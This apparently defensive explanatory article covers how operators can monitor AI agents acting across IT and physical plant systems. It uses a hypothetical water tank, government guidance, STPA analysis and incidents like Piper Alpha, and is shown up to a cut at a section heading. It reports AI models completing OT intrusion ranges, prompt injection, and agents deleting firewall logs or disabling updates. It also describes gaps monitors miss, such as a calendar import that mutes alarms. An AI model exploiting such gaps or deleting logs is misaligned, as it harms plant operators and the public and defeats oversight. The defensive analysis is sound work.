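# Cross-domain behavioural monitoring of AI agents that act in both IT and physical systems

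## AI agents that reach from IT into physical systems

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Most agents work in information technology (IT), which covers the office, business and cloud systems that process data. There they answer email, file purchase orders or write code. Some can also reach operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. An agent with access to both can read an electricity tariff on a website and slow down a pump in response. Cross-domain behavioural monitoring means recording what such an agent does in IT and in OT and judging the two records together. It matters because an agent's steps can each be within its permissions but together endanger a plant, building or machine.

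OT extends well beyond factories. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, defines it to include building management, fire control and door-access systems. A hotel with a networked boiler has OT, even if its staff don't use the term.

A hypothetical drinking-water tank is 5 m high with a floor area of 100 m², so it holds 500 m³. One pump fills it at 120 m³ an hour, and the town draws 70 m³ an hour on average. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that drives pumps, valves and motors, reads the water level and switches the pump on and off to keep it near 3.0 m, the setpoint (the value a controller tries to hold). Operators watch the tank and send commands through a supervisory control and data acquisition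 (SCADA) system, which sounds an alarm at 4.5 m. If the pump never stopped, the water would rise 0.5 m an hour, going from the setpoint to the alarm level in three hours and to the rim in four.

The water company has given part of this work to an AI agent, which plans pumping around electricity prices. The agent may read past levels, move the setpoint anywhere between 2.0 m and 4.0 m, and edit the maintenance calendar. Each is an authorised action, meaning one that the access rules permit when judged on its own.

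### The levels of a plant

Engineers commonly describe the systems in a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges them in six levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the corporate network at the top. CISA still treats the model as a widely accepted way to show how IT and OT relate.

| Level | What sits there | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | The level sensor and the pump |
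| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that switches the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The SCADA screen in the control room |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database of past readings |
| 4 | Business systems of the site | The maintenance calendar |
| 5 | The corporate network | The cloud account in which the agent runs |

Levels 0 to 3 are OT, and levels 4 and 5, which CISA puts in a single row, are IT. Many plants put a buffer network, called a "demilitarised zone", between levels 3 and 4 so that no office computer connects directly to a control system.

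AI is already used at most of these levels, but the type varies. According to CISA, levels 0 to 3 typically have predictive machine-learning models, such as a small model on a PLC that spots odd readings or one that uses historian data to forecast when a pump will need repair. Large language models, which most current agents are built on, typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. CISA lists agents at those levels too. An agent therefore usually starts at the upper levels, and whether it can do physical harm depends on what connects them to the lower ones.

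### How an agent gets from the office to the pump

Plants once relied on an air gap, meaning that their OT had no network link to the outside world. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, by Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells OT security, describes how companies came to replace the gap with many connections, for purposes such as predictive maintenance and remote monitoring. An AI agent can use those connections in several ways.

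The simplest route is a tool connection, a software interface that lets the agent call plant functions as commands. The water company's developers might give the agent one tool that reads the level and another that writes a new setpoint into the SCADA system. This route is the easiest to monitor because every call passes through one known point, under the agent's own credentials if the developers gave it any.

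An agent can also work inside a session that a person has opened. For example, an engineer logs in to the SCADA system from her laptop, leaves the window open, and asks a desktop agent to tidy up the trend displays. The SCADA log records whatever the agent clicks under the engineer's name. Nobody decided to connect an agent to the plant, and the company's inventory of connections doesn't list one.

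The route that is hardest to notice needs no OT access. Plants routinely import instructions, such as production schedules and maintenance plans, from business systems. Suppose the tank's SCADA system imports the maintenance calendar every night at 02:00. If an entry marks the level sensor as under calibration from 06:00 to 10:00, the SCADA system mutes the 4.5 m alarm for those four hours so that technicians can work on the sensor without triggering the alarm. An agent that adds such an entry has changed how the plant behaves without connecting to it. A network log from the OT side would contain only the usual nightly import.

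None of this requires an agent with bad intentions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, describes several ordinary ways an authorised agent can go wrong. An agent whose goal is to keep a server running might disable security updates because they cause reboots. An agent that installs patches might also delete the firewall logs, because someone outside the privileged IT group included that request in the same instruction and the agent's permissions allowed it. An outsider can hide instructions in an email that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. In another of the guide's scenarios, other agents come to trust a procurement agent's output without checking it, so whoever controls one component gains influence over the rest. For the tank, this means the agent editing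 the calendar need not be the one with the pumping job.

### How far agents have come in OT

Most AI now used in OT is simpler than an agent. CISA notes that operators have used machine learning and statistical models in engineering for many years, and that some OT devices now come with AI built in. In most of these deployments, the model produces a forecast or a warning, and a person or a conventional controller acts on it.

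The evidence for agents in live use is weaker. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they don't count them or name a site. The phrase could cover an agent in a water company's billing office as well as one that runs its pumps. CISA's list of uses describes agents as improving business processes at levels 4 and 5, but doesn't distinguish established uses from potential ones. Neither group of agencies gives an example of a language-model agent that writes setpoints to a working plant without human approval. An assessment of a claimed deployment therefore needs to establish whether the agent sends commands to OT, recommends them to an operator, or only reads exported data. Only an agent that sends commands resembles the agent at the tank, though one that recommends them comes close if operators have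 stopped checking its advice.

Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used an AI tool named ALOHA to strengthen the defences of a simulated water treatment plant at a test facility. The work covered a complex attack of more than 100 steps and took three hours. Reconstructing such an attack usually takes weeks, according to PNNL (2026).

Booz Allen published the most discussed trial on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, that represented a manufacturing plant. It had hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, with real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives. The fastest reported run took just over 16 minutes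 from first breaching the perimeter to acting in the control zone, and in another test a model found the robotic arm and moved it.

The models needed human approval before any physical movement. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade report, adds that they needed approval before exploiting any vulnerability, and calls the findings preliminary. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* fairly objects that Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, did not name the models, and has no independent replication yet. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in alarming results.

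Even if its results are discounted, the test contradicts the assumption that a general-purpose model would be lost in an unfamiliar plant. It is less informative about the tank, because Booz Allen's models were breaking in, whereas the water company's agent already has its permissions, and the test doesn't measure how often a legitimate agent misuses them. The 16 minutes also cover only the movement through the network. The water in the tank takes three hours to rise from its setpoint to its alarm level, which is ample time for an operator who knows that something is wrong to respond, but a motor or a robotic arm allows no such delay.

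The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the same kind of ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a complete intrusion. One range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it when AISI first tried the model, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at OT. In results from May 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval around that 30% success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The result may also become outdated quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, the length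 of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both since beaten that trend.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a newer range result, from an enterprise network with no industrial equipment. Both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, but with their safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that there were also no defenders responding.

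Help Net Security's account of the Booz Allen test also mentions a real intrusion, reported by the security firm Dragos in May 2026. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, against several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route to OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Attackers have disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing pressure loss and flooding, but nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

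### What the joint government guidance asks for

Two advisory documents set out what governments currently expect of operators who want to use agents near physical equipment. CISA states that following its document is voluntary.

The December 2025 document deals specifically with AI in OT. CISA and its partners want operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, and they say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system over those that give the AI system standing access to the plant. Operators should set safe operating bounds for their devices, use anomaly detection and behavioural analytics to watch for departures from them, and be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Logs should record the AI under an identity distinct from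 those of people and ordinary machines. This matters in the engineer's open session, where the agent's clicks look the same as hers.

ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote the May 2026 guide for IT environments and refer readers to CISA's document for governance in OT. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys, and systems should refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. While the agents run, operators should compare their behaviour with rules or with behavioural baselines, which are statistical descriptions of normal behaviour, and unusual patterns should trigger an alert or a pause. The agencies also call for several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other, and for denying agents write access to logs. At the tank, such a monitor would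 compare the setpoint the agent reports with the value the PLC is holding, using a record the agent cannot edit.

The two documents differ slightly. A company that followed the May guide literally would probably not let an agent change the setpoint of a drinking-water tank, since few people would call a town's water supply low-risk. CISA does not rule this out, provided that a person can intervene. The phrase "low-risk tasks" also suggests that someone can rate each task's risk separately, and an entry in a maintenance calendar would count as low-risk under almost any such rating.

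Both texts give little detail on method. Neither gives a figure for how far an agent's behaviour may drift before it has to stop, or a procedure for joining IT and OT records into one history. The contributors to CISA's document include Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell monitoring products. Their involvement does not make the advice wrong, but it is relevant to an operator weighing the cost of a monitor.

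### Whether strict zoning makes monitoring unnecessary

Some industrial engineers doubt that this monitoring is worth the effort. They argue that little risk remains in a plant that strictly applies the zones and conduits of ISA/IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Zones are groups of equipment with common security requirements, and conduits are the defined channels that carry all traffic between them. An agent at level 5 can affect the tank only through a conduit. The owner can close most conduits, make others one-way, and limit the rest to a short list of commands. The PLC also refuses any setpoint outside 2.0 to 4.0 m, whoever sends it.

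This argument has considerable merit. CISA's preference for pushing data outward is effectively advice to use zones. In the Booz Allen test, firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start. Monitoring also has drawbacks. A system that monitors both IT and OT has to collect data from both, which requires new connections across the boundary that the zones protect. CISA also warns that false alarms from AI systems distract operators and can lead to further human error.

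Others reply that zoning controls which systems may communicate, but not what anyone does with a permitted connection. The nightly import of the maintenance calendar is a legitimate conduit. The calendar entry has the right format, comes from the right server and arrives at the right time, and no firewall rule can establish whether the sensor needs calibrating. ASD's ACSC supports this reasoning in general terms, saying that static permission checks often miss the context of a changing series of decisions and that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated. It was discussing IT permissions, so applying the point to industrial zones is an inference, though a small one.

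Booz Allen's models often found another route when a barrier stopped them. This is evidence about whether zones withstand an attack, but it has little bearing on an agent that stays within its permissions. People on this side of the argument sometimes cite it anyway, which weakens their reply.

Each side is right about a different kind of plant. If data only leaves the OT network, and operators check and enter every change by hand, a monitor that spans IT and OT will catch little that the zones and operators have not already dealt with. Such plants exist, but there are business reasons to connect IT and OT more closely. Once even one inbound conduit carries something an agent can write or influence, such as a setpoint, a schedule or a work order, zoning does not control how the agent uses that conduit. An owner can find out which case applies by listing the inbound conduits and tracing who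 or what can change the contents of each. The tank has two, the tool that writes the setpoint and the calendar that can mute the alarm, and strict zoning would permit both.

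## Deciding which combinations of permitted actions are dangerous

Access control has the same gap as zoning. An access-control system checks each request separately against a policy that specifies which agents may perform which operations on which objects. The decision doesn't depend on other agents' earlier actions or on physical conditions such as how full a tank is. A hazardous combination is a set or sequence of authorised actions that together create a danger none of them creates alone. The danger depends on the resulting state of the plant, which no single request describes.

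Stricter permissions on individual actions don't solve this. Suppose a plant is in danger only when three conditions hold at once, and a different action causes each condition. Only one of the eight possible combinations of conditions is dangerous. A policy that judges each action alone can either allow all three actions, which leaves the dangerous state possible, or forbid one, which also rules out three harmless states in which that action might have been useful.

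*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies systems that check agents' actions before they run. It calls the danger of combining permitted actions "compositional risk". For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but sending email after reading the file may leak it. AARM would therefore judge each action against the session so far, including what the user asked for and what data the agent has read. Its examples all come from IT, and dangerous combinations are harder to detect at an industrial plant. In the email example, one agent performs both steps in one session, and software can follow the data from the file to the email. At a plant, different agents may perform the steps several days apart, with only the equipment connecting them.

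A policy can also include conditions on the plant itself, such as refusing a higher alarm limit while a standby pump is out of service. This works, but someone must have anticipated the condition, and the access-control system needs the pump's status from the maintenance system. The access-control system is then, in effect, a small cross-domain monitor. It also has to check at the right moment. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's entitlements only at start-up and keep relying on the result.

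### A tank with three agents

The water company's second tank, also hypothetical, is larger than the first and is the worked example from here on. It holds 1,000 m³. Water flows in at a steady 200 m³ an hour, and an outlet pump sends it to the town. The PLC varies the pump's speed to hold the level at a setpoint of 75% full. If the pump stops, the tank gains 1% of its volume every 3 minutes. The SCADA system sounds a high-level alarm at 90%, 30 minutes before the tank would overflow.

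Operators can start a standby pump from the control room in about 2 minutes. If neither pump works, a technician has to drive out and close the inlet valve by hand, which takes 20 minutes. The operators also look at the level every half hour, so they would notice a rise even without an alarm.

Three AI agents share the routine work. On Monday the maintenance agent takes the standby pump out of service in the maintenance system because an inspection is due. On Wednesday the alarm agent, whose job is to reduce nuisance alarms, raises the high-level alarm threshold in the SCADA system from 90% to 98%. On Friday the energy agent uses the energy scheduler to raise the setpoint from 75% to 88%, so the company can store more water and pump it when electricity is cheap. The access rules permit each step, and each has a sensible reason.

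The table shows what happens if the outlet pump then stops, in the worst case, where an operator checked the level just before the pump stopped.

| Changes in force | Pump stop to overflow | Time left when operators find out | Time they need | Overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 min | 45 min | 2 min | No |
| Standby pump out, alarm at 98% | 75 min | 45 min | 20 min | No |
| Standby pump out, setpoint at 88% | 36 min | 30 min | 20 min | No |
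| Alarm at 98%, setpoint at 88% | 36 min | 6 min | 2 min | No |
| All three | 36 min | 6 min | 20 min | Yes |

Any two of the changes leave the technician enough time to close the valve before the tank overflows. With all three, the tank overflows for 14 minutes before the technician closes the valve, and about 47 m³ of water spills.

The alarm change alone cuts the warning before overflow from 30 minutes to 6. The setpoint change doesn't affect that warning, but it shortens the whole rise from 75 minutes to 36, so the half-hourly check no longer makes up for the late alarm. On Friday evening nothing looks wrong, because the pump is running, the level is steady at 88%, and no alarm is sounding. But the company has no safety margin for a pump failure until somebody reverses at least one of the changes.

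### Four kinds of combination

The danger at the tank comes from several conditions holding at once, and the order in which they arose doesn't matter. If the energy agent had acted first and the maintenance agent last, the tank would be in the same state. To detect this kind of combination, a monitor needs the current value of every condition, however long ago it changed. By Friday the standby pump has been out of service for four days, so a monitor that looks back only 24 hours would miss that change.

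Sometimes the same actions are safe in one order and dangerous in another. Suppose the standby pump is back from inspection and the outlet pump is now due for inspection. The town always has a pump if the maintenance agent returns the standby pump to service before removing the outlet pump, but has none between the two steps if the agent reverses them. The plant ends up in the same state either way, so comparing its settings before and after the work would not reveal the gap. The monitor needs a record of the order of events, with reliable times.

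In slow accumulation, many small steps add up to a dangerous change. Suppose the company lets the alarm agent move the high-level limit by at most one percentage point a week. After eight weeks the alarm can still reach 98%, with each step removing only 3 minutes of warning. A rule that only limits the size of each step would allow all eight. The monitor has to compare the current limit with the one engineers last approved, because last week's value has already drifted.

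Finally, several agents can split the actions among themselves. Each of the three agents' logs contains one routine change, so if a company monitored each agent separately, no monitor would have more than a third of the evidence. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, so a split can also occur within one job. Splitting concerns who acts, so it can accompany any of the other patterns. The tank example involves both a split and conditions that add up.

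### Piper Alpha, Hatch and Ukraine

No AI agent took part in the best-known real cases, but people and ordinary software have produced the same patterns.

The Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid separated from the gas. On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of use, awaiting maintenance. Under a separate work permit, a fitter had removed its pressure relief valve and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. Doug Scott and Adrian Bunn, in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), recount that the valve was ready to go back that day, but no lifting equipment was available, so the fitter suspended his permit until the next morning. At about 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that maintenance on pump A had not begun, and put it back into service. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded at about 22:00. The disaster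 killed 167 people.

This is the public inquiry's most likely explanation. Investigators pieced it together largely from testimony because most of the physical evidence sank. On that account, both jobs would have been harmless if the crew had refitted the valve before starting the pump.

The two permits did not refer to each other. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, add that staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room, and filed them by trade instead of by location. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), the crews discussed the pump at the shift change but not the valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve work. A list of open and suspended permits sorted by equipment would have revealed the danger, because an operator who looked up pump A would have found that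 the valve was missing. All the information for such a list was already on paper on the platform. Still, the list would have been only as reliable as the permits, and crews often left out signatures and gas test results.

The fire may have been worse because crews routinely switched the fire-water pumps from automatic to manual to protect divers from the suction. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Macleod and Richardson caution that the explosion may have damaged the system anyway, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety reports that about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module were blocked when crews tested them that May. It is therefore unclear how much the manual setting contributed, but a register of disabled protections, read together with the permits, would have shown that the crew was restarting a pump without automatic fire water.

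*Cyber incident blamed for nuclear power plant shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) describes how a routine IT task shut down a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia for 48 hours. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a business-network computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was designed to synchronise data between the two, and when the computer rebooted, it reset the control system's data. Safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut the reactor down. The company said that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that safety was never at risk.

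A company spokeswoman told The Washington Post that technicians knew about the two-way communication between the business and control networks. The engineer did not know that the software synchronised data in both directions, or that a reboot on one side would force a reset on the other. Comparing the update request with a map of data links would have revealed the problem, because the request concerned a computer that could write to a control system. Hatch is a weaker example of a hazardous combination than Piper Alpha, since it involved one action and an existing connection, and the plant failed safe. It does show that a plant's own staff can overlook such a connection.

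On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. Over the preceding months, they had stolen employees' credentials from the office networks. They used these to log in through the companies' own remote-access connections, then opened circuit breakers at one substation after another with the operators' legitimate controls. Operators regularly open breakers and staff regularly log in remotely, so neither action is alarming alone. Combining the remote-access log with the breaker commands and the shift roster would have shown remote sessions switching off many substations within minutes, with no planned work to explain it.

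Unlike the three agents at the tank, the Ukrainian intruders had no right to the credentials they used, but in both cases the control software received valid commands from valid accounts. The joined record would also have had to be available within minutes, whereas at Piper Alpha the two permits had existed for hours before anyone restarted the pump.

### Listing the combinations with STPA

There are too many possible combinations of actions to check each one for hazards. If three agents have 20 possible actions each, the 60 actions form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three, ignoring order. Nearly all of them are harmless. It is more practical to start from the harm and work backwards, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for doing so. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend STPA for agentic AI, along with a security version called STPA-Sec.

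The premise of STPA is that an accident can happen even when no component has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. Although the devices and the ferries had all worked as designed, the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

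**Losses and hazards.** The analysis begins with the losses that the people involved want to prevent. For the tank these could be an injury (L-1), flood damage (L-2) and an interruption of the town's supply (L-3). The analysts then write down the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions:

- H-1: The tank would overflow sooner than anyone could stop the water rising (L-1, L-2).
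- H-2: The tank cannot deliver water to the town (L-3).

H-1 is true from Friday onwards, although no water has spilled. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component or a cause (such as "standby pump unavailable") at this point, because that narrows the search too early. They also suggest a limit of about seven to ten hazards. The chemical reactor exercise in Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* has only two, a release of toxic chemical and an inability to produce.

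Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the time left before overflow must be longer than the time needed to stop the rise. The company met this constraint before Monday, when it had 45 minutes and needed 2, but it no longer does after Friday, because it has 6 minutes and needs 20.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. Leveson and Thomas note that the drawing alone can expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe action. The tank system has this flaw. The energy agent commands the setpoint and receives the water level and electricity prices, but not the alarm limit or the status of the standby pump. The maintenance agent receives inspection dates, and the alarm agent receives counts of past alarms. None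 of the three has the information to work out how much time the operators would have.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then ask how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four ways, and the table applies them to the tank.

| Problem with the command | Example at the tank |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | The energy agent leaves the setpoint at 88% when the standby pump goes out of service and the alarm is at 98% |
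| A controller gives an unsafe command | The energy agent raises the setpoint to 88% while the standby pump is out of service and the alarm is at 98% |
| The command comes too early or too late | The maintenance agent removes the outlet pump before it has returned the standby pump |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The alarm agent keeps the alarm at 98% after the cause of the nuisance alarms has gone, while the standby pump is out and the setpoint is at 88% |

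The context in each entry matters most. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster while the craft is still in the air, a command that would be correct on the ground. An agent's context includes what other agents have already done, so adding a "while" or "when" clause to each command turns a list of single commands into a list of combinations.

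These questions work poorly for changes that accumulate slowly, because no individual step is unsafe. One solution is to treat the total change since the last engineering approval as a single command. The alarm agent's eight small steps then become one move from 90% to 98%, which the analysts can judge like the others.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. In STPA, a controller's process model is the information it holds about the plant, and accidents often happen when that information is wrong. The energy agent's process model may still contain the 90% alarm limit, which was correct until Wednesday. The company could send the agent the current limit, or have the scheduler refuse high setpoints while the standby pump is out of service.

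The company can also have a monitor watch for the combination, which requires thresholds. If the standby pump is out, the operators need 20 minutes to respond. They have that long if the alarm limit is at or below about 93%, or if the setpoint is at or below about 83%, because the half-hourly check then comes early enough. The dangerous combination is therefore a standby pump out of service, an alarm limit above about 93% and a setpoint above about 83%. To detect it, the monitor needs data from the maintenance system, the SCADA configuration log and the energy scheduler. If one of those systems does not log its changes, the company needs to add that logging before it writes any rule.

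Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, at lower cost. This claim needs independent support, because they are promoting their own method and their handbook refers to workshop presentations for the details. Even without that support, there is a case for using STPA here, because several older methods look for component failures, and all the equipment at the tank still works as intended on Friday evening.

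### Combinations that nobody thinks of

STPA makes analysts ask the same questions about every command in the control diagram, which can reveal combinations nobody had considered. But the analysts also draw the diagram, so they won't ask about connections they don't know exist. If the engineer at Hatch had drawn such a diagram himself, he would have left out the link that shut down the reactor, though colleagues who knew about the two-way communication might have included it. A team for the tank should therefore include someone from maintenance and someone from IT as well as the operators.

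Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the diagram also does not typically show some physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread. On Piper Alpha, the relief valve was about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away from it, so a person standing at the pump was unlikely to notice that the valve was missing. Piping drawings and a walk around the plant can provide some of this information. For the tank, someone walking around the plant might find that an overflow would run into the room with the pumps' electrical cabinets and interrupt the supply.

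Agents make the analysis go out of date faster, because each new tool or agent adds commands to the diagram. Some tools allow too many commands to list, because an agent with a web browser or a command line can do almost anything its account allows. The company can give agents only narrow tools, such as a few defined functions, or it can analyse the changes that reach the equipment, whichever tool produced them. It should also repeat the analysis whenever it grants an agent new access. To catch combinations still missing from the list, it needs methods that do not depend on the list, such as comparing behaviour with a baseline or checking the state of the water.

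## Recording and linking actions across IT and physical systems

A monitor can only assess actions that some system has recorded. At the tank, the three risky changes are in three logs, which different teams keep for their own purposes. The company needs to combine these logs into a trace, a time-ordered record of what one or more agents did across all systems.

### What to record on each side

On the IT side, the record of an action should contain the agent's identity, its task, the tool it called, the arguments it passed, the result, and the person who delegated the task. The arguments are needed because "setpoint changed" alone doesn't show whether the new value was 76% or 88%, and the result is needed because the system may have refused the command. Errico divides identity further into the person, the service account, the agent's session and the privileges attached to each at the time.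 Recording the privileges is useful because they may change before anyone investigates.

For operational technology, the company needs to record writes to controllers, changes to alarm limits, logic downloads (new control programs for a programmable logic controller), sensor values and operators' actions.

| What to record | Where to capture it | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, task and delegating person | The platform that runs the agent | Agents working in a person's open session |
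| Tool call, arguments and result | A gateway between the agent and its tools, or code inside the agent | Tools that the agent reaches another way |
| Controller writes | A copy of the network traffic to the PLC | Changes made at the PLC's own panel |
| Alarm-limit changes | The SCADA configuration log | The agent's name, if it acts through a shared account |
| Logic downloads | A copy of the network traffic, and comparison with the engineers' backup | Downloads over a direct cable, until the next comparison |
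| Sensor values | The historian | Movements between two readings |
| Operator actions | The SCADA event log | Which person acted, if operators share an account |

No single data source covers the whole plant. For example, if the SCADA server itself compares the water level with the alarm limit, it never sends the new limit of 98% to the PLC, so a monitor that read only the traffic between them would miss Wednesday's change.

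The company should also store the values its engineers last approved, because the monitor needs them to detect a limit that rises in small steps. CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with four other US government bodies. Zero trust means checking each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The guide asks operators to put every change through a formal review and to document each decision and configuration detail, and these records would supply the approved values.

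### Why OT capture is usually passive

Companies can monitor office computers by installing software on them or querying them over the network, but neither method works well on old control equipment. CISA warns that ordinary active scanning may knock a legacy device offline. Owners can't install extra software on many embedded controllers, and warranties often restrict it too. The controllers' own logs tend to be minimal.

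Operators usually monitor industrial controllers by copying their network traffic. A SPAN port on a network switch sends out a duplicate of the traffic passing through the switch. A TAP is a separate device that does the same for one cable. The monitor reads the copy and sends nothing to the controllers, so it can't disturb them. CISA maintains Malcolm, an open-source tool that decodes common industrial protocols from such traffic.

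A traffic copy contains only what crossed the switch or cable where it was taken. Some vendors use proprietary protocols that are hard to decode, and encryption would hide the content. CISA considers signing more important than encryption on most OT networks, which suits passive monitoring because signed but unencrypted messages remain readable.

### How an agent's identity disappears at the gateway

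A write command in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, contains the address of the device, a code for the operation, the register to change and the new value. It has no field for a user. According to CISA, most OT networks operate without authentication, so a PLC typically accepts any well-formed write that reaches it.

Suppose the energy agent logs in to the scheduler under its own name and requests a setpoint of 88%. The scheduler passes the request to a gateway, a server that relays commands from the business network to the plant, and the gateway writes the value to the PLC. In the OT traffic, the command comes from the gateway's network address, as would a command from the alarm agent or an ordinary script.

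Secure versions of the industrial protocols wouldn't solve this by themselves. A signature from the gateway proves that the gateway sent the write, but doesn't identify the agent that asked for it. CISA adds that owners often leave the secure features switched off to keep integration simple.

CISA advises against connecting IT and OT identity systems directly, because the connection gives intruders another way in. An agent's IT account may therefore be missing from the OT side by design, even in a well-run plant. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened machine that is the only entry point for remote access. Users must log in to it before they reach the older OT network, and it can record their sessions. A jump host doesn't help identify an agent that acts through a session an engineer has already opened, because the agent's actions would appear under her name.

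### Three ways to restore the link

The company can give every task an identifier when a person delegates it and have each system copy the identifier into its log. The identifier still links the actions after one agent hands the task to another if the receiving agent keeps it. The platform that runs the agents should attach the identifier, because an agent that fills it in itself could reuse an old one. Tracing stops at the first system with no field for the identifier. At the tank, it stops no later than the Modbus write, which has no such field. Errico also cautions that tracing across several agents depends on standards still under research.

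The company can require agents to send all plant commands through one service, called a **broker**. The broker logs the agent, the task and the command, then sends the command under its own account. The PLC receives the write from the broker, but the broker's log identifies the agent behind it. Errico describes a similar gateway for IT tools. Adopting that gateway requires little more than changing the address the agent connects to, but if the gateway fails, the agent's calls fail too. At the tank, such a failure would be mild because the PLC would keep holding its last setpoint. Operators need a separate route for emergencies.

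A broker covers only the commands that pass through it. A firewall can block agents' direct connections to the plant, but it can't make the nightly calendar import or a desktop agent in an engineer's session go through the broker.

**Matching by time and target.** If the energy agent called the scheduler at 14:00:05 and the gateway wrote to the tank's setpoint at 14:00:07, the two records probably describe the same action. This method requires no changes to existing systems, but its matches are uncertain. If the gateway forwards 60 unrelated writes an hour at random times, a 10-second window has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. If the monitor checks only writes to this tank's setpoint, and one an hour is unrelated, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

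The company can combine all three methods. The broker keeps the main record of commands, task numbers link the IT systems, and matching provides a check on the broker. If the traffic copy shows a write to the PLC with no corresponding entry in the broker's log, someone or something has reached the plant without going through the broker.

### Joining the three records at the tank

Simplified, the week's three changes look like this in the company's logs:

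| | Maintenance system | SCADA configuration log | Energy scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday 09:10 | Wednesday 11:25 | Friday 14:00 |
| Account | maintenance-agent | ot-gateway | energy-agent |
| Session | M-4471 | G-0087 | E-2093 |
| Equipment | Pump P-202 | Alarm LAH-200 | Tank T-200 |
| Change | In service to out of service | 90% to 98% | 75% to 88% |

Grouping records by session number produces three groups of one record each, and none of them looks dangerous. Better logging wouldn't help, because three agents carried out three separate tasks on three days. Even a task number passed correctly through every system would differ between the three records. Session and task numbers work when one job contains all the steps, as in Errico's example of an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email.

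Joining by asset works, but it needs an equipment table because the three systems use different names. The table lists P-202 as the standby pump of tank T-200 and LAH-200 as the tank's high-level alarm, so the monitor can assign all three changes to T-200 and find the dangerous combination. Detection doesn't depend on knowing who acted, so the missing agent name in the SCADA log doesn't prevent it. Whoever investigates afterwards will need the name to find out why the limit moved and prevent the same agent from moving it again.

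Building the table takes engineering work. CISA warns that automated inventory tools may give only partial results, particularly on highly segmented networks. An inventory also may not show which pump empties which tank, so someone has to add that from the piping drawings. Equipment that serves two tanks, such as a shared power supply, belongs in both groups.

### What clock errors and missing identifiers do

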